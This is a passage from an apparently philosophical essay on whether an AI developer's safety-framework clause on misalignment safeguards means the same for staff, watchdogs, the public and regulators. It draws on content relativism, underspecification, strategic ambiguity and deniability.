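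A law of this kind might require factories to keep their machines "adequately guarded". An inspector in 1900 accepts a wooden rail, and an inspector in 2000 does not. The law's content could differ between the two inspectors, but it could also be the same for both and demand more in 2000 because machines are faster and better guards are available, just as a rule to drive at a safe speed demands more in fog. Or the legislature may have given inspectors the power to decide what is adequate, in which case the law still has a single content, that factories must satisfy the inspector.

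OpenAI delegated a decision in this way when it let the Safety Advisory Group determine whether the framework covers a model. Delegation gives power only to the readers the text appoints. A change in circumstances also does not help explain how two people considering the same model on the same day could both be right about what the framework requires.

Sweeney finds a better argument for content relativism in cases where the speaker knows that someone else is better placed to settle the matter. In one, Ginger says that Fred might be practising his rumba, and Bing, who has just seen Fred having lunch, tells her he isn't. Ginger can admit that she was wrong, but she can also insist that what she said was true, given what she knew. Content relativism allows both answers, because her sentence has one content relative to what she knew earlier and another relative to what she knows now. People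 usually want to control the content of what they say, partly because others hold them responsible for it, but Ginger has a reason to give up some control because she wants to find out what Fred is doing.

The people who drafted OpenAI's framework were in a slightly similar position. In April 2025 they knew that researchers would learn more about attacks and defences, and they may have wanted what counts as "sufficiently" to change with that knowledge. That would be a reason to judge safeguards by the best information available, whoever has it, but it wouldn't make the commitment require different things relative to different readers. It also wouldn't help with the question of whether OpenAI had made autonomy a condition of the safeguards, since no discovery about AI could settle that.

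### Unsettled, ambiguous on purpose, or deniable

One simpler explanation of why informed people read the same clause differently is that its content is partly unsettled for everybody. King (2024), in *Précis of felicitous underspecification*, describes surfing with a companion, Glenn. Some surfers in a loose group to the south were getting incredible rides, and King said "Those guys are good". He had no exact group in mind, and nothing else in the situation picked one out from several overlapping groups that were equally good candidates. Glenn still found the remark acceptable.

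King thinks that many kinds of expression can work like this, including adjectives that come in degrees, such as "tall". "Large-scale internal deployment" is a plausible example. Perhaps any cutoff between 50 and 500 users would be reasonable, and OpenAI never chose one. A content relativist could say that the cutoff is 50 relative to a watchdog and 500 relative to OpenAI. On King's account, the cutoff is unsettled within that range for both of them, so neither can claim that the text favors its own figure.

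*Metasemantics, context, and felicitous underspecification* (2024) challenges King's view that speakers' intentions give such expressions their values, and the rule by which he thinks listeners take in what they hear. The surfing example is convincing whatever the mechanism is, but it is an easy case. Unsettled wording is harmless in a remark like that one, where nothing depended on who was in the group, but it can cause trouble in a commitment. If King had promised to buy lunch for "those guys", a surfer at the edge of the group would have wanted to know whether the promise covered him.

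A drafter may also leave wording ambiguous on purpose. Eric Eisenberg argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that people in organisations do not always want clarity. A vague statement of values lets groups with different views support the same goal. Academics, for instance, can rally around "academic freedom" while disagreeing about what it includes. Ambiguity also makes it easier for leaders to change direction and to deny later that they meant something inconvenient.

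This could plausibly happen at an AI company. Safety researchers and product managers might both approve a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, each expecting to win the argument about what is sufficient. If so, they would have agreed only because the phrase was vague, and the company would not yet have decided how much risk was acceptable. There is less reason to suspect that the clause on misalignment was worded this way on purpose, because OpenAI presented the unclear wording as something it had only recently noticed, and nobody has published evidence that its staff planned it.

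A third explanation is that the author means something definite but wants to be able to deny it. Elisabeth Camp analyses this in *Insinuation, Common Ground, and the Conversational Record* (2018). A familiar example is a driver who asks a police officer whether they can settle the matter right now. Both know he is offering a bribe, but if the officer objects, the driver can say he was only asking how to pay the fine. Camp argues that the denial need not be believable to work, because the driver never put the offer on record and the officer cannot easily hold him to what he did not openly say.

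A company could use a safety framework in a similar way. A promise to "halt further development" suggests to most readers that work will stop. If the drafters wanted to give that impression while planning to fall back on a narrower reading, they communicated one thing to everyone and prepared an excuse. There is no evidence that OpenAI's drafters did this, but the possibility shows that a company can benefit from two readings even when its text has only one meaning.

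Internal documents could help distinguish these explanations. Drafts might show that nobody had thought about how many users counted as large-scale, that two departments had agreed to leave the phrase vague, or that someone had noted the phrase would make it easier to back down later. It is much harder to think of a document that would support content relativism over all of these. The exception would be a clause whose wording depends on the reader, such as a promise to give each government "the information you need", but there the audience would matter because the drafter had written it into the clause.

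### One clause and four audiences

The clause on misalignment can be used to compare the views. Suppose that OpenAI's account of its intention is sincere, and that it uses a model rated High in cybersecurity throughout the company. Tests suggest that the model lacks long-range autonomy but do not prove it. OpenAI reviews the model's activity after the fact and writes no safeguards report on misalignment. Four audiences might approach the clause as follows:

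| Audience | What it knows | What it may reasonably take the clause to require |
|---|---|---|
| The internal group that applies it | The company's intention, the full test results and the safeguards in use | Safeguards only if the model has long-range autonomy |
| Specialist watchdogs | The published framework and the system card | Safeguards, or at least a written case that the model cannot do the harm |
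| The general public | Company announcements and news reports | Some effective protection before staff rely on a model that could turn against the company |
| A regulator | The published text, confidential summaries and any documents it can demand | Safeguards, or a record that shows why OpenAI could do without them |

The internal group knows most about the model, but it may know only second-hand what OpenAI intended by the clause, since its members may not have been there when OpenAI wrote it. The public knows least, since most people have never seen the clause and have only a general expectation that the company takes precautions.

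Intentionalists and defenders of recoverable meaning both think that a single reading is correct for all four audiences, but they disagree about which one. Intentionalists think it is the internal group's reading, while defenders of recoverable meaning would probably say it is the watchdogs'.

A content relativist would give a separate verdict for each audience and deny that there is any further question of whether OpenAI complied. On this view, OpenAI complied relative to the internal group but not relative to the watchdogs or the regulator. Whether it complied relative to the public depends on whether a review after the fact gives the public enough protection.

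If OpenAI instead made several promises at once, as Cappelen and Lepore's view might suggest, it had to keep all of them, and it broke at least one. If the clause's meaning is unsettled, as in King's example, OpenAI clearly broke it only if it fell short on every reasonable reading. It met at least one of those readings, so it did not clearly break the clause.

In this example, the claim about duties looks more plausible than the claim about content. Whatever the clause means, OpenAI owes the internal group accurate test results, which the group needs to do its job. It owes the regulator the records and truthful statements the law requires. It owes the public assurances that do not mislead, which is why the legal test for deception starts from the people a company addresses. It has invited watchdogs to check its conduct, so it owes them an explanation of how it reads the clause, early enough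 for them to object. OpenAI can have all these duties at once, and most of them do not depend on who is right about autonomy.

The safeguards cannot vary from reader to reader. A company can give a regulator and the public different documents, but its model has the same safeguards whether watchdogs or its own staff are reading the commitment. If OpenAI owes the safeguards to any of these audiences, it has to put them in place.

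### Do the developer and the watchdog still disagree?

Content relativism has trouble explaining what the two sides were arguing about. If Frank says "Jesus loves me" and Daniel says "Jesus doesn't love me", they do not contradict each other, because they are talking about different people. Similarly, on this view, the Midas Project would be correct that OpenAI broke the clause as it applied to watchdogs, and OpenAI would be correct that it complied with the clause as it applied to staff. Each could accept the other's statement without giving up its own.

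OpenAI and the Midas Project plainly thought they disagreed about what the clause required. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording could suggest the stricter requirement but denied that the clause meant this. It did not say that the clause required one thing for OpenAI and another for everyone else. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, not of failing to meet the Midas Project's expectations.

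A relativist can reply that people sometimes disagree about which standard to adopt. Two cooks who know how much chilli is in a curry may still argue about whether it is "hot", because they have to decide whether to serve it to their guests. OpenAI and its critics could likewise have been arguing about which reading should guide the company. This reply has some force, since they did also disagree about that, but it fits an argument about future policy better than an accusation about the past. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had already broken its commitment, and a new standard adopted in March would not show whether OpenAI had broken it in February.

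One could also say that the commitment means the same thing to every reader, but that whether it was kept is relative to a standard. OpenAI and the Midas Project would then disagree about the same claim, that OpenAI kept its commitment, which would be true by OpenAI's standard and false by the Midas Project's. Some philosophers find this view attractive for questions of taste, such as whether liquorice is tasty, where nobody needs a common answer. But people make and accept commitments in order to have a common answer, and a court needs one to decide whether to impose a penalty.

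Someone who believes only that duties vary does not face this problem. OpenAI and its critics can both accept as a plain fact that OpenAI owed the regulator a record it did not owe the public.

### Could a developer choose the most lenient audience?

There is also a practical worry that if OpenAI complied relative to one audience but not another, it can cite the one that suits it. In the example, that would be its own Safety Advisory Group, which had the least demanding reading of the commitment and answers to the company's leadership.

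The best reply is that a promise is owed to particular people, and their understanding of it is the one that matters. Paley's rule supports this, because it interprets a promise by what the promiser believed the other side understood. OpenAI wrote that it wanted the public, governments and other developers to be able to trust that it would follow its framework, so they are the people it made the commitment to. The Safety Advisory Group helps OpenAI keep that commitment, so the group's understanding cannot determine what OpenAI promised outsiders.

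The sender of the funeral invitation sets the guest list by sending the email, and cannot later claim that only the people who misread the date were invited. Likewise, a developer chooses its audience when it publishes its framework and invites people to trust it. Bob is invited even if he never opens the email, and the company may similarly have made a commitment to a member of the public who has never read the framework.

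If a developer's duties depend on how the outside audiences that received its commitment understood it, the developer cannot choose the public's loose expectation over a watchdog's exact one. A person who makes a promise to two people has to keep it to both, and neither can release him from what he owes the other. OpenAI cannot install safeguards for one audience alone, so in practice it would have to meet the most demanding reading, at least where doing so also satisfies the others.

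The rule may even be too strict. A single alarmed reader could set a company's policy by reading its promises extravagantly, and the company could never be sure what it had committed to. The rule therefore has to be limited to readings that are reasonable given what the company told that audience. For the misalignment clause, this brings back the earlier question of whether the text gave watchdogs fair warning of a condition about autonomy. Making duties relative to readers only clarifies whose understanding to examine when answering it.

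A company could also try to avoid commitments to outside readers by labeling its framework an internal manual and stating that nobody outside should rely on it. That would be legitimate, and honest if the company kept to it, but the company could not then cite the manual as a reason for customers or governments to trust its models.

Sometimes no single standard can meet every audience's expectations. Some members of the public might take a promise of transparency to cover the details of how a company monitors its models, while security specialists might take a promise of strong safeguards to rule out publishing those details. A developer can often resolve this conflict by giving audiences different amounts of information, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent when it gave the public a summary of its safeguards and showed the UK AI Security Institute more.
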